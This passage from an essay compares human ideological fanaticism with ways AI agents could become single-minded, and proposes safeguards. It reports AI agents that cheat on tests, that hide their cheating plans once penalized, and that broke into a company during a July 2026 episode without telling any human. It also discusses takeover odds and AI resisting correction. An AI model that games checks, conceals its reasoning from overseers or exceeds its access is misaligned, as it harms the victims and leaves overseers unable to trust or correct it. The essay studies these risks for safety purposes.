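How rare fanaticism is depends on the definition. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) estimates that between 500 million and 1 billion people, about 6% to 12% of humanity, could count as ideological fanatics. The paper calls this estimate highly uncertain and bases it mostly on surveys about support for violence in the name of a cause. Far fewer people organize their lives around one value, and most people who approve of violence never commit any.

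The evidence also suggests that extreme commitments usually need support to last, such as the narrative and network that Kruglanski describes, the guards at Jonestown, or the fear among Mao's officials. This is mildly reassuring about AI, provided that developers don't recreate such conditions.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on how well a system searches, and requires none of these conditions. Human fanatics are often bad at searching. They neglect the odds, and some will trade part of what they hold sacred for a symbolic concession. The closest human parallel may be the Great Leap Forward, in which a bureaucracy that probably contained few fanatics sacrificed nearly everything to one measure.

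People may also be moderate partly because they can do so little. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes asking people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a trustworthy genie made it easy. A yes would show that modest people can want very large changes. But someone who said yes would still care about other things, so great ambition is not the same as single-mindedness.

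### The conditions, one by one

The table lists conditions that seem to have made people more extreme, alongside possible counterparts in AI. "Observed" means that something like the counterpart has occurred in an AI system, even if only in a small test. It does not mean that the system became a fanatic.

| Condition in people | Possible AI counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant need | One reward outweighs the others | Observed |
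| Weakened competing goals | Other goals lose influence during a long task | Observed in tests |
| Punishment of dissent | Training penalizes objections or admissions | Observed |
| Selection for apparent zeal | Developers keep the versions that never give up | Plausible |
| Closed information | Models learn from their own or each other's output | Observed for minor traits, speculative for fanatical values |
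| Deadlines and scarcity | Short time limits and small budgets | Plausible |
| No outside correction | Agents work with nobody able or ready to stop them | Observed for several days |

**One dominant reward.** One reward can dominate even when developers use several, because success is often easier to measure than misconduct. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing a test and loses 1 point if it gets caught breaking a rule. If a forbidden shortcut raises its chance of passing by 40 percentage points and the developers catch it 10% of the time, the shortcut adds an average of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 points, and training will encourage it. MacDiarmid and colleagues rewarded cheating on purpose, and OpenAI rewarded it by accident before the July attack.

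**Competing goals can weaken during a single task.** Pihlakas and Kuriakose's models often neglected one of two goals as a task went on, and Anthropic found that a reminder of a task's limits became less effective after a few more steps. There is less reason to think that training erases older values, since the early preferences of Brown and Young's agents mostly survived a second stage of training.

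**Punishment of dissent.** In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. The company had given more weight to users' approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Punishing a model for what it admits can be worse, because the people in charge lose a warning while the problem remains. When OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker penalized a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing them down. The Chinese officials who kept accurate grain figures to themselves had responded to punishment in a similar way.

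**Selection for apparent zeal.** *Can we just make it lazy?*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that competition will keep companies from building AI that is content with little effort, because customers want their requests carried out. A developer could also select for too much effort without meaning to. Suppose two versions of a model attempt 100 tasks, 20 of which are impossible, and each solves 60 of the other 80. One version reports that it is stuck on the remaining tasks, while the other cheats on ten of the impossible ones and appears to have completed them. A developer who looks only at the scores will keep the version that cheats, because it scores 70 instead of 60. But customers also dislike software that breaks into strangers' computers, which gives companies a reason to select for restraint. Selection by developers differs from a purity spiral, in which the members themselves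 enforce the rising standard.

**Closed information.** A widely used model changes what people write, and developers then train new models on some of that writing. Maier and colleagues expect this feedback to grow as AI becomes more influential, but they leave it out of their main argument because research on it is still at an early stage. Models can also influence one another directly. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others reported that a model trained on lists of numbers written by another model could acquire that model's preference for owls, if both had started as the same model. A preference for owls is far milder than a fanatical value, and most training data still includes writing by many people, so a self-reinforcing fanatical value remains speculative.

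**Deadlines and scarcity.** A deadline might make an agent more extreme if training scores only what happens before a task ends, because harm that appears afterwards never lowers the reward. A believer who expects the world to end soon similarly has no reason to worry about consequences after that. Impossible tasks started the July episode, and some of the agents volunteered to end their runs when they had little budget left, but neither fact shows that a deadline makes an agent more extreme. Researchers could test whether it does by giving agents the same task with different time limits, and by sometimes extending the scoring past the end of the task.

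**AI agents could lack outside correction.** Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents almost never considered telling a human what was happening. Some of Anthropic's models did stop when they had an easy way to quit. The lack of correction is probably the easiest condition to change, since developers can give an agent someone to contact and reward it for contacting them.

These conditions occurred together in July 2026 more than they do in most laboratory tests. That could explain why the agents' behaviour was so much more extreme than a flattering chatbot's, although we cannot tell from a single case which condition mattered most.

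### Where the comparison with people breaks

Kruglanski's theory begins with a need to matter, which language models are not known to have. Nobody has shown that failing a test humiliates them, or that they need a sacred value to hold their identity together. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no motive of their own to survive, dominate or compete. He reasons that living things have drives because they must keep themselves alive, whereas language models produce text for people and take their goals from users' instructions.

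This is a good reason not to expect AI to become fanatical the way a humiliated young man might, but it gives less reason to expect AI to be safe, because the July agents broke into a company without needing any drive to survive.

Heylighen also thinks a true maximizer is impossible, because no computer could evaluate every consequence of every action in the real world. That may be right, but a system could still do a lot of damage by acting on a crude estimate of what would raise its score, just as Mao's officials did harm with their reports without being able to calculate the consequences.

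Copying also changes the risk. People who disagree with a human fanatic can argue with him, arrest him or leave. But if a developer runs a million copies of one model, they will all share any flaw in its values, and copies asked to check one another may miss it. Developers can also test a model thousands of times before releasing it, restore an older version, or retrain all the copies together. This gives them more control than any government has over its zealots, though a fanatical government would want that control too.

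Language models also learn from the writing of both fanatics and their critics. Their training text includes Robespierre's speeches and the work of historians who condemned him, along with suicide notes from Heaven's Gate and interviews with members who left. Heylighen expects models to absorb ordinary human values from such text. But they can also learn to imitate a fanatic, and the surrounding conversation or later training may determine whether a model expresses ordinary values or fanatical ones.

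Good behaviour is therefore hard to interpret. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, warns that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not have values that are 95% nice. Similarly, only a change in circumstances could have shown which of the officials who praised the Great Leap believed in it.

### When the fanatic is the user

An AI with no fanatical values could still serve someone who has them. Althaus and his co-authors write that an AI aligned with Stalin would probably not bring about a utopia. They think the worst outcomes may come from fanatics who control obedient AI, and they doubt that careful reflection would always change these people's minds, since some might still endorse what they want afterward.

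History supports part of this worry. Fanatical leaders have always needed other people. Duch, for example, had to find and train dozens of teenagers to run his prison. Sometimes the people leaders relied on failed them. Robespierre's colleagues voted to arrest him, and Chinese provincial officials quietly sold grain back to starving villages. A leader with a large, obedient AI workforce would depend less on people who might hesitate. Even a small group without a state could become very dangerous if it controlled a powerful enough system.

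Honest AI advisers might also have done some good by giving Mao the harvest figures that his officials were afraid to report, but better information would only have made the staff of S-21 more efficient.

For now, fanatical governments are poorly placed to build such systems. Althaus and his co-authors count only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and put their combined share of the world economy at about 0.5%. Dogma can also hold back research, as it did when the Nazis rejected "Jewish physics". But the Nazis still built the V-2 rocket, and a fanatic might steal an advanced model or come to power in a country that already has one. Safeguards that work only on the AI's values would therefore not be enough, and the essay recommends protecting models from theft, controlling access to the computing power they need, and preventing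 small groups from using AI to seize power.

### Safeguards and the problem of firm limits

Giving an AI several goals is the most obvious precaution against single-mindedness. Pihlakas and Kuriakose's results suggest that instructing a system to balance its goals is not enough, so developers would also have to test whether it keeps doing so through long tasks. Yudkowsky lists other approaches, such as limiting how hard a system searches or making it avoid large side effects, but in 2016 he considered both unsolved.

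Developers could also give an AI some of what it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying unintended preferences that require few resources, as long as the AI has not been caught behaving dangerously and the practice doesn't make it less useful or more ambitious. In the earlier example, if the value of cooperation rises from 10 to 90, the chance of success needed to justify a takeover rises from 10% to 90%. The essay compares such preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person and is usually easy to satisfy. Kruglanski's theory similarly predicts that a need stops crowding out others once it is met. The proposal offers much less protection against a preference that no amount can satisfy.

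Tolerating doubt would mean rewarding a model for reporting that a task is impossible, questioning an instruction or admitting a mistake. Developers would have to avoid penalizing the admissions they rely on to find problems. Too much openness is also risky, because a user who argues for long enough might talk a model into almost anything, as Seckin and colleagues' influencer did with its small role-playing model.

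Outside review helps when reviewers do not depend on the organization they judge. Popper thought planners with great power learn to ignore complaints, and an AI company under commercial pressure could do the same. Reviewers need access, the right to publish, and someone with the authority to act on what they find. They also need ways to check evidence without relying entirely on copies of the model they are investigating.

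Many people also want AI to have absolute limits, such as a refusal to help anyone build a biological weapon. Such a limit closely resembles a sacred value as Katsafanas defines it, because the model would not trade it away or be argued out of it. Heylighen notes that people have absolute values too, such as the rule that parents must never sexually abuse their children, and keeping that rule is not considered fanatical.

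The resemblance is less worrying if the limit applies only to the AI's own conduct. A model can always obey "do not help build a biological weapon" by declining, however many other rules it has. "Prevent all biological weapons" is an open-ended goal that could justify spying on every laboratory in the world. Fanatics typically demand that everyone else honour their values. A rule that only tells the model what to refuse does not require this, and the model can still discuss whether the rule is good.

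Even a narrow limit could be mistaken, and people cannot correct it if the AI resists every change. But if the AI accepts any change from whoever controls it, a fanatic who takes control can remove the limit. Requiring several independent groups to approve a change would reduce both dangers, though it would also delay urgent corrections.
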